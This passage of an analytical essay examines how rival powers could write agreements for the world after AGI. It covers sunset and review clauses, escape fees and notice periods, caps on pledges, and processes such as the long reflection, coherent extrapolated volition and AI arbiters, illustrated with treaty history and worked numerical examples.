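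The guarantee is also relative only to what the original programs would have done. People may still choose more aggressive programs because they expect conflict to do less harm. In the dispute over the territory, North would accept any peaceful share above 4 if the alternative were war. If the alternative is the lottery, North will refuse anything below 6, and East's minimum rises from 2 to 4. A peaceful settlement must now give North exactly 6, whereas before it could have given North anything between 4 and 8.

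This matters most when the parties want to avoid a punishment. Replacing it with something milder for the offender makes a breach more attractive, but they can avoid the waste without reducing the offender's loss. In the deterrence example, East loses 5 and North loses 2 under the punishment. The two could agree at the outset that East will pay North 5 instead. East would lose the same amount as before, so breaking the agreement would still leave it 2 worse off overall, and North would be 7 better off than under the punishment. They have to fix the payment before any breach, because afterwards East will try to keep part of the 7 for itself.

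## Which clauses keep an agreement open, and what does each cost?

Rivals can leave some questions open when they sign and agree on who will settle them later, and within what limits. O'Keefe calls this "constrained temporal decision transmission", meaning that the parties defer some binding decisions to a time when people will know more.

This helps because drafters before AGI face more than ordinary uncertainty. North and East may be unable to write a term for every way the future might go, because they may not know all the possibilities, and some they can name may be too unfamiliar to judge. They could still agree, for example, that a panel will reset the share of wilderness on their planets every 50 years, that the share will stay between 30 and 70 per cent, and that the panel may consider only new evidence about animal suffering. Each side then knows the worst it can expect. But if the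 right share turns out to be 10 per cent, the panel can't choose it. Wider limits would let it do so, but would also allow results that one side fears.

### Agreements with a date in them

A sunset clause ends an agreement at a set date unless the parties renew it. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill argues that such "explicitly temporary commitments" make most sense where people aren't yet wise enough to decide well. His examples are the rights of AI systems and the use of space resources. As Jefferson saw, expiry puts the burden of securing renewal on those who want to keep the old terms.

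Expiry clauses can fail because people make temporary terms permanent. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Congress gave the government new surveillance powers in the Patriot Act and set 16 provisions to expire at the end of 2005. In 2006 it made 14 of them permanent, and it renewed the other two several times before letting them lapse in 2020. An agreement that everyone still needs can also lapse because the parties can't agree on its successor. The parties may also race to strengthen their positions before the expiry date.

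MacAskill also suggests that a term could end after a set amount of computation instead of a set number of years. During an intelligence explosion, AI systems might do centuries' worth of thinking in a few years, so a 20-year term could outlast the period in which people learned the most. Suppose an agreement ends once the world's AI systems have done 100 units of computation, where one unit is the amount they do in the first year. At a constant rate, the agreement lasts 100 years. If the rate doubles every year, they will have done 63 units after six years and 127 after seven, so the agreement ends during the seventh year.

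But computation is a poor measure of reflection, since the systems might spend most of it designing weapons or advertisements. A party that wanted the agreement to end could also run computers just to use up the term. The parties could guard against this by also requiring a minimum number of years.

A staged agreement starts with temporary terms and replaces them with lasting ones after some experience. MacAskill's example is Intelsat, which built the first global communications satellite network and began in 1964 under interim agreements. Talks on definitive agreements started in 1969, and the new terms came into force in 1973. According to MacAskill, making the first terms temporary helped to bring in countries other than the United States. Those countries had reason to hesitate, because the American company Comsat began with about 61 per cent of the votes. The definitive agreements capped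 any member's votes at 40 per cent. The interim terms stayed in force until the new ones replaced them, so nobody risked losing the network during the talks.

Intelsat was a favourable case, however. The other members were catching up with the United States, which accepted a smaller say to keep them in. A country pulling ahead in AI would have much less reason to make that concession.

The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 has a review date instead of an expiry date. It reserved Antarctica for peaceful purposes and froze the territorial claims of seven of its twelve original signatories, some of which overlapped. For 30 years after it came into force in 1961, changing it required the consent of every state with voting rights. After that, any of those states could call a review conference, which could propose changes by majority. If the changes failed to take effect within two years, any member could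 give notice to leave. Forethought suggests that the review arguably made the treaty feasible, because the signatories didn't know how valuable Antarctic resources would prove to be.

No state has called the review conference that the Antarctic Treaty has allowed since 1991. That year, the parties agreed on a protocol that bans mining and has its own review date in 2048. The right to call a conference may have helped to win signatures even though nobody has used it, and it does little to weaken the treaty's credibility, because the treaty continues if a review fails. For the same reason, a review can't force a correction on a state that prefers the old terms.

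The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 let its members decide later how long it would last. Most members promised never to acquire nuclear weapons, while those that already had them promised to pursue disarmament. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted the treaty to last indefinitely, but Italy, West Germany and others did not want to be bound forever to terms that might work out badly. According to Koremenos's *The Continent of International Law*, states were still negotiating the treaty's length six years after the talks began. They settled on 25 years, after which a majority would decide whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods.

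In May 1995 the members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty extended it indefinitely, without a vote, because a majority clearly supported doing so. In return, the states without nuclear weapons got political promises, including a comprehensive test ban by 1996 and efforts towards a Middle East free of nuclear weapons. Countries signed a test-ban treaty in 1996, but it has never come into force, and the Middle East has no such zone. By agreeing to a permanent treaty, the states without nuclear weapons gave up the threat of letting it expire, so they could use that threat only once. Another 25-year term would have preserved their leverage, but it might also have led some of them to prepare for the treaty's end by developing weapons. Drafters who want later generations to have the same choice could permit only fixed-term renewals.

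### What states put in their treaties

These agreements are famous, so they may not be typical. The political scientist Barbara Koremenos studied a random sample of 234 agreements from the United Nations Treaty Series, covering economics, the environment, human rights and security. She reported in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* (2019) that states had designed most of them to end. Over 80 per cent of the economic agreements and just over half of the environmental ones had a fixed term, according to *(Re)discovering the continent*, the opening chapter of her book. Her *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses* (2016) reports that 70 per cent of the agreements let a state withdraw and 19 per cent had an escape clause, which lets a party suspend an obligation under stated conditions. Only 13 of the 234 had none of these three features.

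Koremenos argues that a limited term can make a commitment more credible. The International Coffee Agreement of 1962 divided the export market into quotas. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while many African countries were increasing production each year and wanted room to grow. A fixed term let both groups sign, because each could expect the others to keep to the quotas for a few years. The members changed the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983, and Brazil's share fell from 39.2 per cent under the first agreement to 30.8 per cent under the last. Some treaties without an end date may survive mainly because they require little of their members. Koremenos thinks the coffee agreements arguably required a deeper commitment than the permanent convention against racial discrimination.

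Her 2001 article *Loosening the Ties that Bind* explains this with a model of learning. States expect to gain from an agreement but don't know how it will divide the gains. They find out from experience and can then renegotiate. The more uncertain they are at the start, the more a limited term is worth to them. Noise, meaning variation in results unrelated to the agreement, makes a limited term worth less because states can't tell whether a poor result came from the terms or from bad luck.

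The noisier the yearly results, the longer a party needs to tell whether an agreement is hurting it. Suppose an agreement leaves North 2 units a year worse off than it expected, and chance typically moves its yearly result up or down by 2. After four years the average result has a standard error of 2/√4 = 1, so a loss of 2 is fairly easy to detect. If chance typically moves the result by 4, North needs 16 years to reach the same precision. Moral mistakes may take even longer to notice, since they don't show up in yearly accounts. A very short term could therefore put the parties through renegotiation before they have learned much.

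Later tests fit the model. *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (Koremenos 2005) found that states use fixed terms more when they face greater uncertainty and are more averse to risk, and less when such terms are costly. *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (2014) found that agreements without a fixed term took twice as long to negotiate. States may bargain harder over terms that will bind them for longer, but the subjects they want to settle permanently may also be the hardest to agree on.

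In the model, parties renegotiate in response to new information, but changes in power can also lead them to renegotiate. The political scientist Stephen Krasner has argued that every analysis of international cooperation should take national power into account. Brazil's quota may have fallen because other producers had become strong enough to demand more, rather than because anyone had learned how the agreement worked.

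Learning can also end an agreement. In *Dynamics of Risky Agreements*, Bowen, Lammert and Levkun (2025) modelled two parties whose agreement favours one of them, though neither knows which. Their example is the World Trade Organization, where states learn whom the dispute procedures favour only as disputes arise. Either party can end the agreement at any time by leaving, and each stays only while it is optimistic enough that the agreement favours it. Bowen and colleagues show that such agreements generally end too soon or last too long. Vague terms make them last longer by slowing learning, while precedents can end them earlier by making it too clear who will benefit.

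Evidence from a sample of treaty texts is limited. The sample covers only formal agreements and excludes those too vague for anyone to check, according to Koremenos's 2009 working paper on the project. The legal scholar Laurence Helfer writes in *Flexibility in International Agreements* that researchers know much more about how states write flexibility clauses than about how they use them. The states in the sample were also able to break their agreements, so the data don't show how a fixed term would work if an AI enforcer made breaking them impossible.

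### Leaving the answer open

An option gives one party the right to make a decision later, on terms fixed now. O'Keefe gives the example of a landowner who offers a plot for $5,000 and, in return for $100, promises to keep the offer open for 30 days. The buyer can use that time to find out more about the land. North could pay East for the right to cut the share of wilderness from 50 to 30 per cent at any time in the next century. East would know exactly what it might lose. But North could only use the option as written or not at all, so the option would be of limited use if North learned that 10 per cent was best, or that a different kind of wilderness would prevent most of the suffering.

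If the parties haven't planned for a change, the law may excuse them from their obligations. O'Keefe gives examples from American contract law. Builders repairing a grain elevator don't have to finish if it burns down through no fault of theirs. But a shipowner who agreed to carry wheat from Texas to Iran for a flat rate must complete the voyage even if the Suez Canal closes and the distance grows from 10,000 miles to 13,000.

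Treaties also have default rules for ending or leaving them, which apply when states haven't agreed on their own. *Terminating Treaties* (Helfer, 2012) counts thirteen articles with such rules in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. One contains the doctrine of *rebus sic stantibus* ("things thus standing"), which lets a state leave after a fundamental and unforeseen change in circumstances, if those circumstances were an essential basis of its consent and the change radically transforms what it still has to do. According to a scholar whom O'Keefe quotes, no state has ever won a court case with this argument.

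Hungary tried to use the rule on fundamental change of circumstances to get out of a 1977 treaty with Czechoslovakia to build dams on the Danube. It argued, among other things, that people now knew more about the environmental damage the dams could do. The International Court of Justice rejected this argument in 1997, saying that such advances in knowledge had not been completely unforeseen and that the treaty already had terms that let the two countries take account of them.

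This reasoning would make the doctrine hard to invoke for a treaty about the world after AGI. Its parties would sign because they expected radical change, so they could hardly say later that they hadn't foreseen it. The doctrine also doesn't apply to treaties that establish a boundary, and a share agreement that divides up star systems might count as one. Parties who want a way out should therefore write it into the agreement.

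The parties could keep an agreement open by using broad standards, such as a duty to take "reasonable care", which let someone else decide later what the words require. Two American publishing cases show that this works when a court has something to measure the standard against. In one, the court enforced a promise to market books with "due professional skill and competence" because it could refer to the normal standards of the trade. In the other, an author and a publisher had promised to use their "best efforts" to agree on a new contract, and the court refused to enforce the promise because it could not tell how much effort was enough. A treaty that required "fair treatment of digital minds" would have no established practice behind it. Its meaning would depend almost entirely on whoever interpreted it, so each side would want to control the interpreter.

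The parties can also set a goal for future negotiations, since a bare duty to negotiate achieves little. Under a 1994 model agreement for exploration and production in Qatar, if a new law affects the contractor's financial position, both sides must negotiate in good faith towards an equitable solution that "maintains the economic equilibrium" of the agreement. A judge can then compare the result with that goal. But like the default payments described earlier, such a goal can preserve an unjust balance.

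If talks fail, an outsider can decide. Companies often use an expert to settle technical questions, such as what a business is worth. The expert's decision is final unless the expert was biased, colluded with one side or departed significantly from the instructions, so most honest mistakes stand. At the start of many large construction projects, the parties appoint a dispute board, usually three neutral experts, who can deal with disagreements before they grow. Arbitration is more like a trial, except that the parties choose the procedure, the tribunal and the questions it may decide. An agreement can require them to negotiate first and arbitrate only if that fails.

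Such outsiders may not last as long as the agreement. O'Keefe reports advice against naming a particular expert before a dispute arises, because that person may have died or acquired a conflict of interest by the time one does. It is better to name a body that will appoint someone. Over a century, though, that body could disappear or come under one side's control. Outsiders may also split the difference, which is reasonable in a dispute over a bill but not in one over who can suffer. Some people hope that AI could judge such questions better.

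### What should it cost to escape?

Rosendorff and Milner's *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (2001) models two countries that have agreed to keep their trade barriers low. From time to time an industry presses its government for protection, and nobody can predict how strong the pressure will be. Let *B* be what the government would gain by giving in, and *k* the penalty for using the escape clause. Let *K* be the largest penalty the government would accept rather than cheat and lose the agreement for good.

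As long as *k* is no higher than *K*, the government keeps its barriers low when *B* is less than *k*, and otherwise accepts a penalty to escape for a while. If *k* is too low, governments escape all the time and the agreement achieves little. If *k* is above *K*, a government under enough pressure abandons the agreement. A government that escapes accepts the penalty openly, for example by lowering another trade barrier, and its partner tolerates the escape because it may need one too. No outside enforcer has to impose the penalty, though someone must check that the government carried it out. Like the penances described earlier, the penalty would not restrain a country about to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

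Rosendorff and Milner's figures suggest that governments use an escape clause less when they have to compensate others for using it. Between 1975 and 1990, American industries brought 92 cases under the law that implements the trade escape clause, and 13 industries got relief. Governments around the world used anti-dumping rules more than 2,000 times between 1970 and 2001. These rules let them raise duties on goods that they say foreign companies are selling too cheaply, without compensating anyone. The two figures cover different countries and periods, so the comparison is rough.

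Parties could charge for reopening a treaty in the same way. Suppose that reopening the terms would be worth 2 to North if its reasons were opportunistic and 6 if they were good. With a fee of 3, North would lose 1 in the first case and gain 3 in the second. Any fee between 2 and 6 would deter only opportunistic reopening. But if North could break the treaty and lose 5 in cooperation, the fee should also be below 5. At a fee of 5.5, North would gain only 0.5 by paying to reopen the terms for good reasons, but 6 − 5 = 1 by breaking the treaty.

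A fee for reopening the terms doesn't separate opportunism from a sincere change of mind if both are worth the same to a party. If each is worth 6 to North, it will pay a fee of 3 and refuse a fee of 7, whatever its motive. A fee may even favour the wrong party. A government that has come to see a practice as cruel might be able to raise only 2 to end it, while one that hopes to take its neighbour's territory would pay 6. Any fee low enough for the first government to pay would also let the second reopen the terms.

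Taking away the material gain might work better. If a party that reopens the terms must hand over any resources it gains from the change, an opportunist who hoped for 6 units gets nothing, while a party that wants to end cruelty still gets what it wanted. This is how Davis's trust, described earlier, blocks profitable changes but not moral ones. However, someone would have to measure the gain, and the rule would not stop a party that wanted to impose its religion on others.

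Parties can also make each other wait before leaving. Helfer reports that most clauses allowing a state to leave a treaty require notice, usually of 6 or 12 months, but not reasons. A country can leave the International Monetary Fund at any time, whereas the Energy Charter Treaty continues to protect existing investments for 20 years after a country withdraws. The Paris Agreement on climate change didn't let countries give notice for the first three years, and then required a year's notice. President Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave, but it could not do so until November 2020, and it rejoined under a new president 107 days later.

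A notice period tends to deter a party that wants to exploit a temporary advantage more than it deters one whose change of mind will last. But anyone the old terms harm has to wait too. During an intelligence explosion, a year's notice might also give one side enough time to become dominant.

### Limiting the damage

Some safeguards reduce the harm a bad deal can do without making the deal easier to change. One of Forethought's suggestions is to cap the share of their future resources that people may pledge early on, for example at 10 per cent. They could then decide how to use the other 90 per cent based on what they learned later.

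A cap of this size would preserve much of the benefit of a great-power deal. In the race between North and East, suppose the winner must give the loser 10 per cent of its 10,000 units. The winner keeps 9,000, and the loser ends up with 1,001. Both sides value every tenfold increase equally, so an even chance of either result is worth about 3,000 guaranteed units to each (√(9,000 × 1,001)). Without a deal the race is worth 100 units to each, and an even split would give each 5,000. The winner would also gain less by breaking this deal than by breaking an even split. But one side's values would still govern 90 per cent of the future. The cap also has to cover all of a party's deals together, or the party could pledge 10 per cent ten times.

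Forethought also suggests an impartial process for voiding deals that were mistakes when the parties made them. Courts already release people from some contracts because of duress, unconscionable terms or certain kinds of mistake, but poor judgement alone isn't enough. The proposed process could void a deal if a party seriously misjudged the terms, given what it could have known at the time. People who lost a fair bet would still have to pay. The parties could also agree in advance that the deal will lapse if a particular future AI model judges that it was poorly conceived.

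This test would catch some moral mistakes. George Mason and other delegates condemned the slave trade at the Philadelphia convention in 1787, so the delegates who protected it could not have claimed to be unaware of the objections. But the test would miss mistakes that nobody could have recognised at the time, such as a belief about digital minds that only later science disproved. Parties who lose from a deal will also be tempted to describe bad luck as bad judgement, and judges who know how things turned out may think a mistake was more obvious than it was. Every sound deal that judges void by mistake makes other promises less credible.

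Forethought also considers requiring people to show that they understand a deal before they make it. This would protect some people from selling their future for too little, as many Russians did with their vouchers, but it would also shut out others who had good reasons to sign.

Drafters can combine most of these tools. For example, they can cap what each side pledges and let an arbitrator decide whether the conditions for escape have been met.

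| Tool | Benefit | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Sunset or reauthorisation clause | Old terms need fresh support to survive | Parties make the terms permanent, or race before the date |
| Staged agreement | Parties gain experience before they settle lasting terms | The stronger side dictates the next stage |
| Review date | Reassures doubtful signatories at little cost to credibility | Whoever benefits from the old terms blocks any change |
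| Option | Both sides know exactly what may change | The best reform is one that the option doesn't cover |
| Changed-circumstances rule | Can release parties from obligations that no longer make sense | Courts almost never apply it to treaties, and it excludes changes that the parties foresaw |
| Broad standard | Later knowledge can shape what the words require | Control of the interpreter becomes the prize |
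| Duty to renegotiate | Brings the parties to the table | Talks fail, or restore an unjust balance |
| Third-party ruling | Ends a deadlock | Someone captures the judge, or errors become final |
| Escape clause with a fee | Relieves pressure without ending the deal | Rich opportunists pay, and poor reformers can't |
| Notice period | Filters out passing motives | Victims wait, and power may shift in the meantime |
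| Cap on pledges | Limits the cost of a bad deal | Parties add up many small pledges, and the winner still dominates |
| Voiding for mistakes visible at signing | Undoes deals that were unwise from the start | Losers claim mistakes, and moral discoveries come too late to count |

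## Can parties bind themselves to a process of reflection instead of a result?

North and East could leave the share of wilderness on their planets open and bind themselves only to a way of settling it. They would fix who takes part, how those people or systems deliberate, and how the answer takes effect. They would not have to list the possible answers beforehand, so they could reach a result that neither power had thought of when it signed. People do this on a small scale when they agree in advance to accept a jury's verdict.

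An agreement to follow a process of reflection still has a commitment problem. Suppose that a simple compromise would give each of two powers 5 units a year, while under a process of reflection the one judged right would get 8 and the other 1. If each is 60 per cent sure that it will be judged right, each expects 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 1 = 5.2, and both sign. At even odds each would expect only 4.5, so they sign because both are overconfident. After the verdict, the loser will want to go back to the compromise, and only an enforcer can prevent that.

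### A pause for thought

The best-known proposal is Ord's three-phase strategy for humanity, which *What is existential security* explains. People first reach "existential security", where the risk of extinction or another permanent catastrophe is low and stays low. They then work out what kind of future would be best, in a phase called the Long Reflection, and try to bring it about only after that. In interviews collected in *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020), MacAskill imagines perhaps 10 billion people debating for 10,000 years.

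Such a delay might lose little of the value at stake. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, discussing his essay *Decoupling deliberation from competition*, guessed that each year's delay in settling space loses about a billionth of that value. At that rate, a delay of 10,000 years would lose about 0.001 per cent, and a million years about 0.1 per cent.

The parties to a long reflection would mainly promise to do nothing irreversible until enough of them agreed on a direction. MacAskill wants them to lock in as little else as possible, and to leave even the method of moral reasoning open. They would commit only to things that help on almost any moral view, such as better knowledge, more empathy and more time. AI systems would offer arguments and perhaps create new moral experiences, but people would make the judgements, at least at first. MacAskill thinks it would be reckless to tell obedient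 AI systems to figure out what is right and then do it.

The economist Robin Hanson rejects the idea of a long reflection. In *'Long reflection' is crazy bad idea* (2021), he argues that many small local choices are correlated, and that within a few decades they add up to changes that are enormously difficult to reverse. Preventing such changes for centuries, he says, would take far stronger and more intrusive coordination than preventing nuclear war or pandemics, and would amount to a world government. It would also change people's values, because those who grew up in a static world of discussion might come to consider it ideal. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* adds that restrictions on physical progress could undermine people's rationality and capacity for moral progress.

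*Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, a discussion, replies that Hanson doesn't share the goal of making the future good by present values. Even if that is true, people who do share the goal could still end up with a world government. A better reply is that Ord asked for something narrower. He wanted people to be confident about their broad aims before "each bold and potentially irreversible action", and guessed that a bare minimum of binding international rules would be enough. Hanson accepts that people might slow change in a few limited areas for limited times, and rivals may not need more than that. For example, North and East could ban launches to other stars for 50 years and let everything else change.

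But a narrow ban leaves most dangers in place. Lukas Gloor, whom MichaelA quotes, argues that we need to worry least about a future run by careful thinkers who are willing to change course. He expects most future suffering to come from things unexpectedly passing a point of no return. A promise to reflect later is therefore worth little unless something also keeps the parties safe during the intelligence explosion.

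### Predicting what people would want

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed a process that would not require people to wait. A very powerful AI would predict what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". It would then act where those predicted wishes agree.

In Yudkowsky's simplest example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so an AI that understood what he wanted would give him B. In a harder example, Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is protecting other people. The AI can see that his real motive is hatred, that he believes hatred never justifies killing, and that he would be horrified by his decision if the hatred faded. It therefore concludes that Fred doesn't really want Steve dead.

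The AI would consider how strong and clear a preference is as well as how many people hold it, so a strong and clear preference held by 10 per cent of people might prevail over a weak and confused one held by 60 per cent. It would leave the options open where it could not predict what people would decide. It would also need less agreement to prevent something than to bring something about. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that our distant successors will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. Yudkowsky thinks this is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecake that exists.

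Yudkowsky wanted this process to include moral growth, with the AI looking far enough ahead to find practices that seem normal now but that people will one day see as they now see slavery, and acting on that discovery early. The procedure itself could also be rewritten, replaced with something like a legislature, or shut down if people were predicted to want that. He at first included rules that made the AI compromise between people's wishes, but later left them out of the starting version. He argued that if people must compromise even over whether to keep compromising, they will almost never be able to stop. Mutual release has the same weakness when it is the only way to change an agreement's own amendment procedure.

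Nobody knows how to build such a system. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* recommends the idea only to someone extremely confident that they can align an advanced AI with complicated goals. Rivals would also be unable to check the system's prediction without holding the debate it was meant to replace.

### Dividing first and reflecting later

Christiano proposes that people do their own reflecting, protected from competition, by which he means everything from making money to fighting wars. Competition pushes people to adopt whatever ideas and AI systems help them win. AI systems would instead compete on people's behalf and keep them safe, while the people take their time and later decide how the systems should use what the systems have gained. His model case is a world with secure property rights and a high quality of life for everyone. MacAskill has suggested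 a simple version, dividing the universe equally among 10 billion people, perhaps a thousand galaxies each, and letting them trade.

This is a share agreement in which each owner reflects separately. Early on, though, people may not understand space well enough to divide it sensibly. Christiano suggests that they could instead all agree to defer to a deliberative process that is flexible enough to deal with surprises.

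One party may also win the competition before slow talks end. Christiano's remedies, which he calls weird, would preserve the parties' early ignorance of who will win. The parties could agree not to look at the result until they have a deal. Or the winner could later divide the resources according to an accurate prediction of what both would have agreed to if neither had known who would win. The winner would have to be bound to this in advance, because after winning it would have a strong reason to break its word.

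Protecting reflection from competition also removes a check on bad reasoning. Christiano describes a community whose habits of thought are so poor that it keeps reaching insane conclusions. Normally it would lose influence to people with more accurate views, but with a guaranteed share it can act on its mistakes forever. Wei Dai, a frequent critic of such proposals, suspects that human deliberation got as far as it did only because of competition. Dai points out that the norms of the European Enlightenment spread largely by conquest, or because other societies feared conquest or wanted to match Europe's living standards.

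Dai expects failures of deliberation to destroy more than half of the future's potential value. Christiano guesses that easy mistakes, which the wisest people alive could avoid, will destroy about 10 per cent and harder ones another 10 per cent. Competition might halve the loss from easy mistakes, so by his figures protecting people from competition could sacrifice about 5 per cent. Neither has much evidence for these numbers. Christiano thinks the main danger from easy mistakes is that people will lock in a poor view, so he is inclined to restrict some of the binding commitments that AI would make possible, even if people want to make them.

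### Asking an AI on an agreed date

In the deal between Ava and Ben described earlier, a future AI model would answer the moral question on which the payment depends. Forethought suggests that the parties could also agree in advance when to ask it, and which tests of fairness, openness and rigour the model must pass. The model would then review what people have learned, do its own reasoning, and either rule for one side or declare the deal void. The model has no personal relationship with Ava or Ben, its biases may be easier to examine than a human judge's, and it may have a record of answering many similar questions fairly.

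North and East could agree to set wilderness at 30 per cent if the arbiter finds that the average wild fish suffers more than it enjoys life, and at 70 per cent otherwise. This would be easier to enforce than an open-ended reflection, because both would know the possible results when they signed. It would also be less open, since the arbiter could choose only between those two figures.

| Process | Who reflects | What the parties fix | When the answer takes effect |
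|---|---|---|---|
| Long reflection | People, with AI advisers | A ban on irreversible steps | When enough people agree |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | An AI that predicts people's wishes | Whose wishes count, and how to predict them | When the AI finds enough agreement |
| Shares first | Each owner separately | Who owns what, and protection from attack | Whenever an owner decides |
| AI arbiter | An AI model | The model, question, date and possible results | On the agreed date |

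### No process is neutral

Yudkowsky admits that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision". Suppose North has 1 billion people and East has 3 billion, and that after reflecting, 80 per cent of North's people and 30 per cent of East's would vote to abolish wilderness. If every person has one vote, 42.5 per cent are in favour and the proposal fails. If each power has equal weight, support averages 55 per cent and it passes. If 1 billion digital minds also vote, all in favour, it passes with 54 per cent even when each voter has one vote. A power that can predict these results will fight as hard over who votes and how votes are weighted as it would have fought over wilderness.

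Some moral questions have to be answered before the reflection begins. A review of Ord's book argues that several ethical debates can't wait for the Long Reflection, and who takes part in it seems to be one of them. Yudkowsky would start with all living humans and let their predicted wishes decide whether to include chimpanzees. He also prefers a collective process to one that grants each individual their own wish, because a collective can later let individuals go their own way, while separate individuals could never change the rules that separated them. But a collective process gives the majority power over the minority at the start, and the majority might keep it.

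Yudkowsky chooses a fair process by asking what advice you would give to an enemy who was about to build a superintelligence and sincerely wanted to avoid a terrible mistake. He imagines al-Qaeda programmers advising an atheist American Jew in that position. They can't expect him to follow the Qur'an, so they tell him to consult what all humanity would want if it knew more, and he would give them the same advice. Each side can accept the process because it expects humanity to come to share its view. At least one side will be disappointed, so they may stop agreeing on the process once they see its result.

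### When both powers claim to have learned something

If a treaty's terms can change in response to moral learning, every party has a reason to claim it has learned something. Suppose a treaty sets wilderness at 50 per cent and lets an arbiter change the figure if either party has learned something morally important. Thirty years later, North says that most wild animals suffer more than they enjoy life, and asks for 10 per cent. East says it has come to see wild ecosystems as valuable for their own sake, and asks for 90. North's proposal would gain it 20 units a year from building on the freed planets, while East's would earn it another 8 units a year from tourists.

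The arbiter learns nothing from these announcements, because each power would have made its announcement even without a change of mind. It needs a test that sincere parties usually pass and pretenders usually fail. Suppose the arbiter initially puts the chance that such a claim is sincere at 20 per cent, and that 80 per cent of sincere parties and 20 per cent of pretenders pass the test. A party that passes then has a 0.16/(0.16 + 0.16) = 50 per cent chance of being sincere. Passing a second, independent test of the same quality raises this to 80 per cent.

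The arbiter could test North in several ways:

- East's own scientists could check the facts behind the claim, such as how many young animals die soon after birth and what they feel.
- The arbiter could look at whether North follows the same principle where it is costly, for example by giving up factory farming.
- It could ask whether North still wants the change if it has to hand over the 20 units.
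- It could make North state its principle without naming either power, and accept the same principle in cases where East benefits. Yudkowsky applies a similar rule when he says he would delete people's own names from any advice they gave him about who should control an AI.

East would find it harder to support its claim with facts, since no observation could show that ecosystems are valuable for their own sake. It could show that it is sincere by giving up the tourist income and protecting ecosystems at home at its own expense, but this would not show that it is right. Similarly, North's claim about animal suffering may be true even though North stands to profit from it. The arbiter should therefore use evidence of sincerity to decide which claims to consider, and then judge the arguments for them.

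Suppose East's scientists confirm what North said about the animals, and East still thinks the ecosystems are worth the suffering. No further test will settle that disagreement. The arbiter could order whatever both principles support, such as wild planets with many plants but few animals that can suffer, and otherwise leave the figure at 50 per cent. Even the demand for checkable claims isn't neutral, because it favours moral views that depend heavily on facts.

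### Who judges the judge?

An arbiter that can rewrite a treaty is as tempting a target as the system that enforces it. It can also be biased without being bribed or hacked, because AI models learn from texts and training methods that their developers choose. If the developers are all in North, their model may treat North's assumptions as common sense, and so may the people who design its fairness tests. As with the enforcer, a majority vote among several models would not correct a bias that they all share.

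Yudkowsky's general rule is to trust nothing until you see that it works better than you do. This is hard to apply to a moral judge, because nobody has a list of correct answers. The parties could test one on moral questions that people have since settled. For example, they could train a model only on texts from before 1780 and ask it about the slave trade. If its answer condemned the trade and gave good reasons, that would be some evidence that its moral judgments weren't limited by the prejudices in its sources. But the test covers only mistakes people have already recognised.

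### Endless reflection and unwelcome answers

A process also needs a way to finish. Hanson warns that if ending a long reflection requires a strong consensus, any small group might be able to veto the end, and the reflection could continue forever. If 20 groups must all agree and each has an independent 95 per cent chance of doing so, the chance of consensus is about 36 per cent. With 100 groups it is less than 1 per cent. Requiring only three quarters of the groups to agree would avoid this problem, but it would mean overriding the rest. A deadline would also avoid it, but whoever benefited from the interim terms could stall until the deadline passed. Christiano imagines a much shorter reflection than Ord does, perhaps ten years or a generation, and isn't sure that people will have even that long.

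People may also reject the result of the process. Yudkowsky considers appointing a "Last Judge", who would review the predicted outcome before the AI acted and could only approve or reject it. But he doubts that the past should have a veto over the future. If Americans in 1800 had seen the America of 2000, many would have been horrified, and even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. Signatories with a veto would probably block some of the corrections they most needed, but without one they might have to accept a monstrous result from a faulty process. They could not rely on their horror to distinguish a needed correction from a monstrous result.

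Yudkowsky's idea of "distance" suggests a partial solution. He distinguishes conclusions people would readily accept once someone explained them, conclusions that would take long education and argument to accept, and conclusions people today could not understand at all. North and East could let the process act at once on conclusions that are easy to explain, and delay the harder ones while people studied them. They could let the incomprehensible ones stop an action but never require one. This would slow some moral progress, but it would limit what a faulty process could do before anyone noticed.

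### Staying committed while becoming aware of more

Decision theorists study a similar problem for a single agent. Suppose someone will toss a coin and ask you for $100 if it lands heads. If it lands tails, they will give you $1,000, provided they predict that you would have paid on heads. Before the toss, being willing to pay is worth 0.5 × $1,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $450 on average. After the coin lands heads, paying just costs you $100. An "updateless" agent pays anyway, because it follows the plan that looked best before it knew the result. The loser of an early deal between great powers would keep it for the same reason.

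But an updateless agent may have fixed its plan before it thought of something important, especially if it was racing to commit before its rivals. *Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023) proposes a way for such an agent to change its plan without becoming unreliable. Its example is a game of chicken in which Alice faces a rival who can predict what she will do. If she plans to swerve whenever he drives straight, he will drive straight and she will get −1. If she commits to driving straight whatever happens, a normal rival will foresee this and swerve, and she will get 0. But a "crazy" rival will drive straight anyway, and she will crash and get −10. If the probability of a crazy rival is *p*, committing to drive straight gets her −10*p* on average, which is better than the −1 from swerving only if *p* is below 1/10.

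Suppose Alice has never thought of crazy rivals and commits to driving straight. Then she sees her rival driving straight, and the possibility occurs to her. An open-minded updateless agent would take three steps:

1. Work out what probability she should have given to crazy rivals at the start, if she had thought of them.
2. Work out which plan would have been best at the start, given that probability.
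3. Follow that plan from now on, as far as her earlier actions allow.

If she decides that the probability should have been 5 per cent, driving straight was worth −0.5 and swerving −1, so she keeps driving straight even though her rival is doing the same. If she decides that it should have been 20 per cent, driving straight was worth −2, so she swerves.

Much of the commitment survives, because Alice never asks what would be best for her now. Neither bad luck nor pressure from a rival releases her. She changes course only if the new possibility would have changed her original plan. Forethought's proposal to void deals that were mistakes at signing has a similar aim, but it covers only what the parties could have known at the time, while Alice can also correct for things she had not conceived of. Macé and colleagues leave open whether agents should also be open-minded about their values, so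 they have not shown that the method works for moral discoveries.

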